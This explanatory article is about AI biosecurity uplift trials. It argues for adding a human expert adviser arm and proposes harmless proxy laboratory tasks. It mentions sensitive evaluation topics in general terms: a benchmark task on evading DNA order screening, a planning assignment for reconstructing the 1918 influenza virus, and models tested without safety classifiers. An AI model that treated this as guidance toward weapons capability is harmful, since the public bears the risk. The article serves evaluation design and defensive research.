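# Giving participants a human expert adviser in AI biosecurity uplift trials

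## AI uplift trials and their missing human adviser

An uplift trial measures how much access to an AI system improves people's performance on a task. The organisers divide participants into groups, usually at random, give the AI to one group but not another, and compare the results. In biosecurity, which aims to prevent accidental and deliberate outbreaks, the participants are mostly novices with little or no laboratory experience. The AI is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. AI companies and research institutes run these trials because a model's score on a biology exam doesn't measure what a person could do with its help.

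Each group in a trial is called an arm. The control arm works without AI and represents what people could have managed anyway. Uplift is the difference (or ratio) between the two arms. If a share *p*(AI) of participants succeeds with AI and a share *p*(control) succeeds without it, the difference is *p*(AI) − *p*(control). Uplift therefore depends on the control arm as much as on the AI. If the control participants had a good teacher, the measured uplift would probably fall, even though the AI was the same.

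*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of comparison matters. The study, by the AI data company Scale AI and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer. Novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. They also beat specialists on three of the four question sets for which specialists' scores were available. But the LLMs alone often did better than the novices using them.

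Biosecurity uplift trials have mostly compared AI with the internet. Members of an internet-only arm may search the web but not use AI. Whether they can also get help from other people differs from trial to trial. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives the usual justification, which is that AI should be compared with the most easily accessible alternative, the internet. This is sensible if the question is whether a new model gives a lone novice anything that a search engine did not.

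Often, though, the worry is that AI could take the place of a knowledgeable person. The same essay points out that a website cannot help in real time when somebody gets stuck, whereas a sufficiently advanced model might act as a true assistant and supply tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that is hard to write down and that people usually learn through practice or from a mentor. Zhang and colleagues likewise worry about expert-level support on tasks that used to require an expert's help. A trial that compares AI with the internet cannot test these claims, because it does not compare AI with such a person.

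### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that the research nonprofit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The researchers describe it as the largest and longest trial of LLM help for novices in a physical laboratory. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Over eight weeks, they had 39 four-hour sessions (156 hours) to attempt five tasks that together model constructing a virus from its genetic sequence.

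The trial randomly assigned 77 people to the AI arm and 76 to the internet-only arm. The AI arm had everything the internet-only arm had, plus access to the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. All participants received four hours of training in using LLMs before the assignment, to give them a common baseline. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which arm each came from.

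The main measure was completion of a core sequence of three tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production). Four people (5.2%) in the AI arm completed it, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet-only arm. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are about as consistent with AI greatly reducing the success rate as with AI doubling it. One more completion in the AI arm would have nearly closed the gap. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language account of the trial, acknowledges that one or two lucky participants can change the result, and adds that many experts had predicted a larger effect.

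There were signs of a modest benefit on individual tasks and steps. In the AI arm, 68.8% of participants succeeded at cell culture, compared with 55.3% in the other arm, a difference just short of the conventional threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059). The AI arm also did better on 21 of the 22 procedural steps the researchers tracked. These results are for models from mid-2025, and newer ones may do better.

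The most important feature of the design here is that it cut participants off almost entirely from people who might know the answer. Hong and colleagues wanted to simulate a novice who acquires laboratory skills without outside assistance, so they blocked email, messaging apps and chatrooms. Participants could read discussion forums such as Reddit and Biology Stack Exchange but could not post, comment or vote. Staff taught laboratory safety but gave no technical instruction. The task descriptions stated a goal but not a method, and participants had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Participants also could not study the subject at home.

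Under these rules, no participant in either arm could ask someone who had done the work before. If a dish of cells puzzled them, participants in the AI arm could photograph it and ask a chatbot, and those in the internet-only arm could look for a video.

The headline result therefore has two possible readings, which a two-arm trial can't tell apart. If a third group had been able to consult an experienced molecular biologist and 40% of it had finished the core sequence (an invented figure), the AI of mid-2025 would look like a poor substitute for a human helper. If only 7% had finished (also invented), the tasks were probably too hard for any novice to complete in 156 hours, whoever was advising, and the AI arm's 5.2% would be weak evidence about the quality of the AI's advice.

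The researchers had expected cell culture to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet-only arm managed it without one. Both arms also named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM. Watching a demonstration may provide a good part of what a mentor would, but how much more a real mentor would have added is unknown.

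### What other control groups could use

Two studies from 2024 set the pattern, but both are now out of date as evidence about AI. In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), 100 participants answered written questions about the stages of making a biological threat, half of them with GPT-4. In Mouton, Lucas and Guest's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), small teams at the research institute RAND acted as attackers and wrote plans, some with the help of LLMs from summer 2023. Neither study found a statistically significant effect of LLM access.

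Later planning trials had different results. Anthropic gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and those with Claude 4 models scored much higher than the internet-only group and made far fewer critical errors. The company presents this as an important update to the RAND result. RAND itself has since published *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025).

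*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot in which ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no wet-lab experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein.

| Trial | AI tested | What the control group could use | Help from other people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI (2024, historical) | GPT-4 | The internet and participants' own knowledge | Rules name AI, not people; proctored sessions |
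| Mouton and colleagues at RAND (2024, historical) | Two LLMs from summer 2023 | English-language internet; no dark web, no print | Teammates, in cells of three |
| Anthropic, planning trials | Claude models, including Claude 4 | Basic internet resources | None mentioned |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues at Los Alamos | ChatGPT o1 | Any online material except AI | A specialist helped stuck participants in both groups |
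| Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI and SecureBio | Several, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 | Web search and "other information sources" | Control rules name LLMs, not people |

The last column is uneven. Hong and colleagues specified exactly which kinds of human contact they forbade and why. The other trials' rules mostly concern AI and documents, so the label "internet-only" can cover rather different situations. RAND's suggested team included at least one member with relevant biology experience, so someone in its control condition could ask a colleague, which nobody in the Active Site trial could do.

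The Los Alamos pilot comes closest to having an adviser. When participants said they were stuck, a subject-matter expert stepped in, for example by helping to word another prompt without giving away the next step, and offered brief guidance before a second attempt. The aim was to get everyone as far through the procedure as possible. But the expert helped both groups, so the trial did not compare people who had an expert with people who didn't.

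The help also made it harder to interpret the comparison that the pilot did make. Within two attempts, three of the five control participants and four of the five with ChatGPT completed all three days of work. It is unknown how many of those three control participants would have finished with the internet alone. Romero-Severson and colleagues write that the control group's good performance suggested the task was too easy to reveal uplift, but they warn against taking this as ground truth because of the help.

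### What an adviser arm would add

An adviser arm is a control group whose members may use the internet and consult a human expert, the adviser, provided by the study. The adviser answers participants' questions during the trial but does not do the task or grade the results. A trial that also had an AI arm and an internet-only arm would show how much the adviser helps beyond the internet alone, and how that compares with the AI's help.

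Most of these trials already include experts, but in roles other than adviser. Half of OpenAI's participants were biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and they were randomly split between the arms, as the students were. With GPT-4, the experts' accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, though neither difference was statistically significant. The experts' scores measure how much AI helps people who already have the knowledge, but not how much a novice would gain from a human expert's help.

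Experts also grade the plans that participants produce. Mouton and colleagues had four specialists in biology and four in security score every team's plan, and Anthropic had biodefence experts mark plans against a detailed rubric. Graders see a plan only once it is finished, too late to help the participants with it.

Of the ways trials use experts, the benchmark score is the most likely to be mistaken for an adviser arm. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, specialists answered questions alone, with 15 to 30 minutes for each and any resource except LLMs or colleagues. Even when novices with LLMs beat those scores, the result doesn't show that an LLM helps a novice more than an expert would, because the scores measure how well specialists answer alone. An adviser's value to a novice also depends on whether the novice notices the problem and can describe it, whether the adviser asks the right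 question back, and whether the novice can act on the reply.

Much of an adviser's knowledge can fail to reach the novice. In the same study, the LLMs alone often outscored the novices who were consulting them, which is evidence of this loss with AI advisers. As much might be lost with a human expert, or less if the expert is good at spotting what a beginner has misunderstood. Finding out would require a trial in which novices consult experts.

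(An advisory board is something else again. Hong and colleagues consulted one on the design of their study and on the ethics of publishing it, but it was there for the organisers.)

None of the six trials described here had an adviser arm, and searches have found no other published biosecurity uplift trial that did. Such an arm would therefore probably be new. But AI companies also run uplift trials as part of their internal testing, and an adviser arm could have been used in an unpublished trial or gone unnoticed in the long safety report that accompanies a new model.

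Giving participants a human adviser raises several practical problems. A specialist who knows enough to be useful may also know things that create an information hazard, the risk that true information spreads and helps someone do harm. The task has to be harmless but still teachable, the people involved need screening, and ethics and biosafety bodies have to approve an arrangement they may not have seen before. Qualified specialists are scarce and expensive, and few can spare weeks for sessions. They will also differ in how well they explain things, so the trial needs a way to keep their help comparable, and enough advisers and participants that one gifted teacher does not determine the result.

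## Deciding what an adviser arm should measure

Before tackling these problems, the organiser has to decide what the adviser arm is for, because the choice of task, advisers and sample size all depend on it. An adviser arm can help answer three questions:

1. Does expert help improve novices' results on this task at all?
2. How does the AI's help compare with an expert's?
3. When novices fail, is it because they received bad advice or because they lack practised skill?

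The trial should test whether expert help improves results rather than assume it does, because experts can misjudge what novices find difficult. When Hong and colleagues planned the Active Site trial, they assumed that 18.8% of the internet-only arm and 40.4% of the AI arm would complete the core sequence. The actual rates were far lower, and the researchers write that the work proved considerably harder for novices than expert consultation and pilot tests had suggested.

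A convenient way to compare the AI with the adviser is to calculate the share of the adviser's benefit that the AI provides:

share = [*p*(AI) − *p*(control)] / [*p*(adviser) − *p*(control)]

Here *p*(control) is the success rate in the internet-only arm. Suppose 10% of participants succeed with the internet alone, 20% with AI and 50% with an adviser. The AI adds 10 percentage points and the adviser adds 40, so the AI provides a quarter of the adviser's benefit. A share of 1 means the AI helps as much as the adviser. If the adviser helps at all, a negative share means participants do worse with the AI than without it.

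The formula gives unreliable results when advisers barely help. If the rates were 6% in the internet-only arm, 8% in the AI arm and 7% in the adviser arm, the share would be 2, but differences this small could easily be due to chance, so they wouldn't show that the AI is twice as good as an expert. Organisers should always report the three rates, and calculate the share only if the adviser arm clearly did better than the internet-only arm.

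### Reading the results of three arms

The most informative results are those in which the adviser arm changes the interpretation of the other two.

| Internet-only | AI | Adviser | Likely meaning | What to check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Low | Low | The task is too hard, or the time too short, for novices with any of this help | Whether participants consulted their advisers; progress on individual steps |
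| Low | Low | High | Expert help works, and this AI does not replace it | Whether the AI's advice was wrong, or right but not followed |
| Low | Middling | High | The AI provides part of what an expert would | The steps at which the AI arm falls behind |
| Low | High | High | The AI is about as useful as this kind of adviser | Whether the trial is large enough to rule out a sizeable difference |
| Low | High | Low | The AI is more useful than this kind of adviser | Whether advisers were slow, hard to reach or barred from answering |
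| Middling | Low | High | The AI misleads participants or wastes their time | Transcripts of conversations with the AI |
| High | High | High | The task is too easy to reveal either kind of help | Speed and quality of the work, or a harder task |

Three low rates are the hardest result to interpret. The task may be beyond any novice in the time available, or the advisers may have been unhelpful. Final success rates can't distinguish between these explanations, so the trial should also record progress on each step. If participants with advisers got much further than the others before failing, the advice was useful but they lacked the time or practice to finish.

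The AI arm could plausibly beat the adviser arm. A chatbot answers within seconds, can take any number of elementary questions and covers more fields than any one specialist. Novices may also ask it questions they would be embarrassed to ask a person. Such a result would be important, but it would apply only to advisers working under any limits the trial set on their time and answers.

### Bad advice or lack of practice

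Tacit knowledge is a common explanation for novices' failures in the laboratory. Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that delicate laboratory procedures depend on muscle memory and sense memory. If this is the main obstacle, improving the written advice will not help novices much, but a better model could make a large difference if the advice is bad.

There is now some evidence for the second explanation. SecureBio and RAND analysed the Active Site participants' conversations with LLMs and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*).

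The analysts focused on one part of the cloning task that requires no manual skill. Before assembling anything in the laboratory, participants had to choose the right DNA fragments from a bank of 17 and a suitable method for joining them. An LLM with enough context should be able to help with these choices, which were recorded in laboratory notebooks.

The original results made this choice look easier than it is. Of the 77 people in the AI arm, 60 requested materials, and the trial's staff coded 56 of these requests as correct. Only 12 people went on to make the right product, which suggested that the problem was their lab technique. But many of the 56 requests included other fragments besides the correct ones. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the notebooks for what each person had used in the final attempt and found that 27 of the 60 had used a wrong combination. Another four had the right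 fragments but the wrong method.

That leaves 29 people who could have succeeded, and 12 of them did. The success rate for the hands-on step could therefore be as high as 41%, compared with 21% of the original 56.

Of the 65 people in the AI arm who did not make the product, the largest group, 31, used a design that could not work. Another 17 never requested materials, and 17 had a workable design but did not succeed with it. Those last 17 were more than half of the people with a workable design, and lack of practice remains a plausible explanation for many of their failures.

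Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that people with a wrong design might have failed at the bench anyway. The 29 with a workable design may also have been the more careful participants, in which case 41% is too optimistic for the rest. A wrong design also doesn't prove that the AI gave wrong advice, because the participant may have left out information the model needed or ignored a correct answer. The analysts found that mid-2025 models coped much less well with poor prompts than 2026 models do, so the quality of the answers depended partly on the quality of the questions.

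An adviser arm would test the bad-advice explanation directly. A specialist in cloning should notice an unworkable design and ask for any missing information before approving a design. If all 60 people who requested materials had used a good design, and 41% of them had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12, or 32% of the arm instead of 16%. A success rate near 32% in the adviser arm would support the bad-advice explanation. If participants with advisers nearly always had a good design but succeeded no more often than the AI arm, lack of practice would be the better explanation.

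A good adviser would help with technique as well as design, so a higher success rate could come from either. A trial can separate the two by recording each participant's design, then giving everyone in all three arms a correct one before the practical work starts. This is better than comparing only the participants with good designs, because it keeps the randomly assigned groups intact and the comparison of practical work fair. The drawback is that the trial can no longer measure how many participants would have finished the whole task with only the help of their own arm.

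It's also worth recording how participants use their help. Zhang and colleagues' coding scheme has categories for people who asked an LLM for the right option, people who did their own analysis and asked for explanations, and people who checked an LLM's claims before using them. Coders could sort questions to human advisers in much the same way, then see whether a participant received wrong advice, asked a question too vague to answer, or disregarded a good reply.

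### Which expert to simulate

"Expert help" can range from a short email to months of supervision, so the study plan has to define the person it is simulating. A useful definition comes from *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) One of its criteria is whether a model's instruction is as accurate, clear and deep as that of an educator who has a PhD in a relevant field and experience teaching complex technical subjects to non-experts.

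In the study, specialists applied this criterion to attack plans that novices had written with a model's help. They rated each plan as far short of expert level, near expert (the level of a PhD student or teaching assistant), equivalent to expert level, or beyond it. The model met the criterion if at least 10% of ratings fell in the top two categories, and in biology 19% did.

Yet the model did not materially improve the biology plans compared with web search. An improvement counted as material if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the measure's range, both for plans written from scratch and for revised ones. Gupta and colleagues conclude that expert-level instruction is now a baseline capability of the model and doesn't by itself show in which domains the model provides uplift.

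The 19% is hard to interpret because no PhD-level educator taught any of the participants, and the specialists only graded. If novices had written plans with such an educator's help, the model would look close to the human standard if 25% of those plans had received expert-level ratings, and far below it if 90% had (both figures are invented). An adviser arm could provide that comparison, using a harmless task in place of the attack plan.

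The definition also requires teaching experience, which a list of publications would not show.

Two other kinds of expert would set different standards. A colleague who answers a few emails may know just as much, but replies the next day and hears only about problems the novice has noticed. A mentor at the bench can see a mistake as it happens, demonstrate the movement and have the novice repeat it. An AI that outperforms the colleague might still be much less helpful than the mentor. A finding that AI was "as good as an expert" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of expert the trial used.

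The experienced educator is the best choice for most trials. Gupta and colleagues find that AI companies' safety frameworks largely treat expert-level instruction as part of what makes a model dangerous, and the educator could provide that instruction. The email correspondent would suit a study of casual help, and the bench mentor would suit a study of how much a lack of practice limits novices.

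### Chat, video or in person

The same educator will be more or less useful depending on how participants can reach them. There are no trials to draw on, so the comparison below is based on how each form of contact works.

| Form of help | Real-life counterpart | Demand on advisers' time | Comparability with a chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text chat, on demand | A knowledgeable friend who is usually online | Moderate: one adviser can serve several people, but somebody must be on duty | Closest, especially if both can receive photographs |
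| Text, with replies within a day | A colleague who answers emails | Low | Same medium, but much slower |
| Video, by appointment | A tutor or paid consultant | Fairly high: one participant at a time | Limited: the adviser can watch and demonstrate |
| Video, on demand | A remote supervisor | High: advisers also have to wait for calls | Limited, though the timing is closer |
| In person at the bench | A laboratory mentor | Highest | Poor: the adviser can notice problems without being asked |

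Different kinds of adviser would need very different amounts of specialist time. A group the size of Active Site's internet-only arm (76 people, 156 hours each) would spend 11,856 hours in the laboratory, and giving everyone a personal mentor throughout would take as many hours of specialists' time. If one adviser could handle ten people by text chat, the total would fall to about 1,200 hours.

Staff may be a tighter constraint than money, though. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, the main barrier to more trials like Active Site's is talent, especially excellent operations staff. A trial on that scale took four people's dedicated focus for over a year. An adviser arm would give operations staff more work, because they would also have to manage appointments, video links and visitors to the laboratory.

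On-demand text chat is the sensible default for comparing an expert with a chatbot. Both arms then use the same medium, so a difference between them is more likely to come from the quality of the help than from the adviser watching the participant work or physically helping. Researchers can also compare the adviser's chat transcripts with those from the AI arm. If the AI being tested can watch live video, the adviser should be able to do so too.

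A small extra group with mentors at the bench would help answer the question about practised skill. If text advisers made little difference but bench mentors made a large one, novices would seem to lack something that text cannot easily convey. If neither made much difference, the novices probably needed more time to practise, or the task was too hard. But the extra group would be expensive, so a trial with limited funds should assign participants to the three main arms first.

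### The objection that the baseline is unrealistic

Most malicious novices don't have a specialist to help them. A virologist asked for weeks of advice on a suspicious project might refuse or report the person asking. On this view, an adviser arm represents a situation that rarely arises, and the internet-only arm is the right baseline because it resembles what an attacker would have.

The objection is correct about a trial that replaces the internet-only arm with an adviser arm. Such a trial could find that AI adds nothing compared with a good teacher, and a careless reader might take this as reassurance about people who have no teacher. When a trial includes both arms, comparison with the internet-only arm measures what AI adds to an attacker's likely resources, and comparison with the adviser arm shows whether that addition is large or small by human standards. This matters because willing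 experts are scarce, and that scarcity no longer protects anyone if AI can provide what an expert would.

*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses "control" for the comparison group used to identify an effect within a study, and "baseline" for a reference point that puts the size of the effect into context across studies or over time. An adviser arm is constructed as a control group but is mainly useful as a baseline.

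*RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (2026) draws on interviews in July and August 2025 with 16 people who had run, or were running, uplift studies of LLMs. The researchers started from published studies, asked interviewees to suggest others, and approached 53 people in all. The interviews covered 16 studies, including six on biology or biological risk and three that the interviewees did not expect to publish. Two researchers independently coded each transcript for recurring themes. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, so the sample is less informative about the companies' internal trials. The study is a preprint, which RAND has also circulated as a working paper to invite informal peer review.

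The interviewees described wide variation in controls. Some studies allowed only basic internet search or tools without AI, while others gave participants access to human experts or alternative software. Paskov and colleagues don't identify the studies that used experts or say what the experts did. Expert access therefore has some precedent among uplift studies, but the paper doesn't document a design that a biosecurity organiser could copy.

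One interviewee pointed out that a control group always has some technology already. Programmers had autocomplete before they had AI coding assistants, for example, so a study of the assistants measures what they add to autocomplete. The interviewees advised stating which earlier tool or way of working the AI is meant to replace, and choosing the control that matches the decision the results will inform. They also suggested defining standard sets of controls for common settings and consulting the people who will use the results.

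For an adviser arm, this means writing down in advance that the AI might displace, for example, an experienced teacher available by chat, and what a company or regulator would do if the AI proved nearly as useful as the teacher. Another interviewee proposed recording expectations about a study's real-world implications before it begins. An organiser could do this by deciding at that point how to interpret each row of the results table.

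A practical version of the objection is harder to answer, because the adviser arm takes participants from the other two. With 150 participants, three equal arms have 50 people each, while two would have 75, so adding the adviser arm makes it harder to detect a difference between AI and the internet alone. If the organiser only needs to know whether a model helps novices working alone more than a search engine does, they should probably leave the adviser arm out.

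### Cheaper substitutes

Researchers can avoid hiring advisers by comparing the AI's scores with experts' scores on the same tests. SecureBio has collected expert scores for several biology tests, so this comparison costs almost nothing extra. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses them to assess Beam, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). On questions about laboratory work with human pathogens, Beam scored 61%. The reference score was 31%, which is higher than the median for expert biologists. On a virology troubleshooting test, Beam scored 52% and the experts scored 21.1%.

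The same report shows that these test scores may be a poor guide to how well a model can help a novice. In one trial, ten people without a scientific or technical education spent five hours using Beam to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. Nine of them scored zero. Writing the plan was much harder than taking a multiple-choice test, and Beam may have refused some requests, since it refuses dangerous biology questions more often than most of the models in the report. Still, an organiser who had only the test scores would have expected novices with Beam to do far better.

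The Beam trial also used another substitute for an adviser, a second AI model as the comparator. Ten other participants did the same assignment with Kimi K3, a rival open-weight model. Neither group knew which model it was using, and each had to rely on its model alone. A specialist marked the plans against 14 weighted indicators. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but eight of the ten people with Kimi K3 also scored zero. One person in that group scored 56, and the other nine averaged roughly one point.

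Reflection AI describes this as a slight observed safety advantage for Beam but acknowledges that the result isn't statistically significant. That is a reasonable reading for a company that wants to know whether its release adds to the risk from models already available. Reflection AI also concludes that neither model offers material uplift to novices. The trial can't support that conclusion because no participants worked with the internet alone. It also had no adviser arm to show whether five hours was enough time for a novice with any helper.

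Comparing each model with its latest rival can also hide a large change in absolute capability, because the reference point moves gradually. One of the practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues warned of this "boiling frog" problem. Ten successive models could each be only slightly more helpful than the one before, so every trial would find a negligible difference. Human advisers are a steadier reference if later trials recruit advisers of similar ability and give them the same task and rules.

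## Replacing weapons tasks with harmless ones an adviser can teach

The organiser should choose the task before looking for advisers, because the task determines who can advise. A molecular biologist can teach a stranger to clone DNA much as they would teach a new student, but they cannot reasonably agree to coach strangers through a plan for reconstructing a virus that could serve as a weapon, which was the assignment in Reflection AI's trial. Good answers would spread dangerous knowledge, and if the biologist held back, the trial would measure their caution instead of the value of their help.

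This rules out an adviser arm in trials where participants plan an attack. The alternative is a proxy task, which is harmless but requires some of the same skills as a dangerous one. Two laboratory trials provide examples.

### Active Site's five tasks

None of the five tasks in Hong and colleagues' trial used a dangerous organism. Participants first diluted a dye to practise pipetting. They then grew human cells that had tested negative for human pathogens, and joined pieces of DNA into plasmids (small rings of DNA). Next, they produced adeno-associated virus, a harmless virus that cannot replicate by itself. Finally, they measured the amount of RNA in a sample. The RNA was unrelated to the virus.

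| Task | What counted as success | Internet-only arm | AI arm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pipetting | Accurate and consistent dilutions | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture | Healthy cells after three rounds of growth and transfer | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | Two plasmids with the correct DNA sequence | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | A minimum quantity of the harmless virus | 12% | 18% |
| RNA measurement | A valid calibration, and an estimate within a factor of two of the true amount | 7% | 10% |

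None of these differences was statistically significant. Participants could attempt each task as often as they liked, so a low success rate means most people had not succeeded when time ran out.

Each task also had an easier milestone, which shows partial progress on the hard tasks. In RNA measurement, for example, 18% of the AI arm produced a valid calibration, compared with 9% of the internet-only arm.

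The researchers had to change some of the standards. On the second day, they lowered the pipetting standard for moving on to the next tasks, because few people were meeting the original one. After the trial, but before they knew which participants had used AI, they cut the required quantity of virus to a fifth of the original. The new quantity reflected what the staff could achieve and the small amounts of DNA that participants had received. As a result, 18% of the AI arm succeeded at virus production, but only 13% reached that task's milestone, which was supposed to be easier but used a different measurement.

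An organiser can avoid some of this by having a specialist first do the task with the same materials and equipment participants will get. If the specialist struggles, advice won't be enough for a novice to complete it.

### A skill that was supposed to need a mentor

In the internet-only arm, 55.3% of participants succeeded at cell culture without a mentor, even though the task seems ideal for an adviser arm. The cells have to stay free of contamination, and the person growing them has to judge their health by eye. Olvera describes biology as an apprenticeship, closer to plumbing or surgery than to other sciences, in which people learn by watching somebody and then failing repeatedly under supervision.

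Hong and colleagues call this much higher than anticipated, though they had assumed 53% when calculating their sample size. The result contradicts a common belief about how people acquire the skill but matches what the team's pilot work suggested.

The trial doesn't rule out that a mentor would have helped. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and eight weeks, and those who took a reasoning test at the end averaged about 115, on a scale where 100 is typical. Even so, it took about 45 days for half of the internet-only arm to succeed, and nearly half never did. A mentor might have helped some of those people succeed, or helped the others succeed within two weeks.

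Organisers should not choose a task just because it is reputed to need a mentor. If they use cell culture, they should record how long each person takes as well as whether they succeed. The AI arm succeeded about six days sooner on average, a clearer difference than the one in success rates. An adviser's effect might also be clearer in the time taken.

### The Los Alamos pilot

Romero-Severson and colleagues chose a single procedure that takes about three days. The ten novices put a ready-made piece of DNA into *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium, and tried to make the bacteria produce a harmless, easy-to-detect reporter protein. Each of the first two days generally ended with an overnight wait to see whether the bacteria grew. Mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by their mass, then showed whether the protein was there.

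| Stage | Internet-only group | ChatGPT group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passed day 1, first attempt | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Passed day 2, first attempt | 1 of 4 | 3 of 5 |
| Passed day 3, first attempt | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 |
| Made the protein, within two attempts | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

With five people in each group, these figures can't show whether ChatGPT helped, but they do show that novices got stuck on day 2. One person in each group passed all three days but had no detectable protein at the end. An adviser could easily talk someone through every step of an experiment that still fails, so the trial should assess the final product as well as the steps.

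The procedure is practical for an adviser arm because it is short enough that a specialist could support a participant from beginning to end without committing a whole summer. Its main weakness is that it may be too easy, although this is uncertain because participants who got stuck received help.

In the researchers' early trials with a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, the model's instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button on machines that had none. A human adviser who had used the same machine would not make that mistake, but a specialist from another laboratory might not know the machine either. If the trial is meant to compare general expertise with AI, advisers should not get a private tour of the laboratory. Participants in every arm could have the manuals instead.

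Other wet-lab examples are scarce. Gupta and colleagues list an eight-person trial by Anthropic from 2025, which found no evidence of uplift.

### Written and computer-based tasks

A third option is to use tasks that don't need a laboratory. Participants could answer questions, design an experiment or write code, and an adviser could help them from anywhere. Zhang and colleagues gave novices up to 13 hours for the longest of their computer-based problems, which is enough time for several conversations with an adviser. But many of the study's questions concerned dangerous biology, so a trial arm with an adviser would need different ones.

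*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on three computer-based tasks: writing code for a robot that handles liquids, designing DNA fragments that will join together, and getting past the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. The first two could suit an adviser arm if the DNA were harmless, but no organiser should ask an adviser to teach the third.

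A trial could also judge the robot task by a physical result, without anyone having to learn to use a pipette. In three laboratory experiments, Liu and colleagues ran code from an OpenAI model on a real robot, which assembled DNA with the expected sequences. A trial could test novices' code in the same way.

But these tasks may put human advisers at a disadvantage. Every agent in the study did better than the median human expert on all three tasks. An AI arm might therefore easily beat an adviser arm, but we could infer little from that result about laboratory work. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares Zhang and colleagues' large effect with Active Site's small one and suggests that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical work. The two studies also differed in their participants, models and time limits, so the comparison is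 only weak evidence.

Written plans have a similar limitation. Reflection AI acknowledges that its planning trial did not capture laboratory skill, troubleshooting or access to materials, and that nobody tested whether the plans would work. In an adviser arm, participants could instead plan a harmless task, such as producing the Los Alamos protein, and a laboratory could test some of the plans.

Computer-based tasks work well when the main aim is to compare the quality of advice, but testing whether people can carry out the advice requires a laboratory. Cloning combines the two, because participants design the DNA on a computer before they assemble it.

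### How to choose a proxy

No published procedure covers the choice of a task for an adviser arm. The one below adapts the lessons of the two laboratory trials.

1. List the skills that the dangerous activity requires, in general terms. Examples are preventing contamination, choosing the right materials and working out why an experiment failed. The list should not name a pathogen or set out the steps of an attack.
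2. Match the skills to ordinary laboratory or computer work, and write down any that have no match.
3. Check that the task is harmless and commonly taught.
4. Pilot it with novices, some with only the internet and some who can also consult an adviser.
5. Reject the task if nearly everyone passes without an adviser, or if nearly everyone fails even with one.

For the third step, Romero-Severson and colleagues set the useful standard that no likely mistake should create a hazard. A task that starts with harmless materials fails this test if somebody could combine them into something dangerous, even if the instructions never call for it. A "commonly taught" technique widens the choice of advisers, because the organiser can recruit people who teach it in university courses and doesn't need anyone with experience of dangerous pathogens.

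Asking experts how hard a task will be is a poor substitute for running the pilot. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions). Before the Active Site results were known, the median virologist predicted that 30% of the internet-only arm would complete the core tasks, and the median superforecaster predicted 8%. The actual figure was 6.6%. The groups were small and the differences between them uncertain, but the virologists' overestimate suggests that a few specialists may misjudge a task's difficulty.

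Pilots can also give misleading estimates. Hong and colleagues assumed, based on pilot simulations, that 58.5% of the internet-only arm would succeed at cloning, but only 18% did. They suggest larger pilots or longer trials.

Suppose 4 of 20 novices in a pilot succeed with the internet alone and 12 of 20 succeed with an adviser (invented figures). The 95% confidence intervals for the success rates are about 6% to 44% without the adviser and 36% to 81% with one. A pilot this size is enough to reject a hopeless task but not to decide the size of the main trial. According to METR, the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, so it's worth paying for a decent pilot before committing to a similar trial.

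Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend a task that very few or no people in the control group can complete. That advice suits a trial with two arms, but if a trial adds an adviser arm, novices must also be able to complete the task with good help. A task that nobody in the internet-only arm completes is fine if half the people with advisers finish it. As a rough rule, an organiser could reject a task if more than 80% of pilot participants pass with the internet alone, or if fewer than 20% pass with an adviser. These cut-offs are a matter of judgement, and no trial has tested them.

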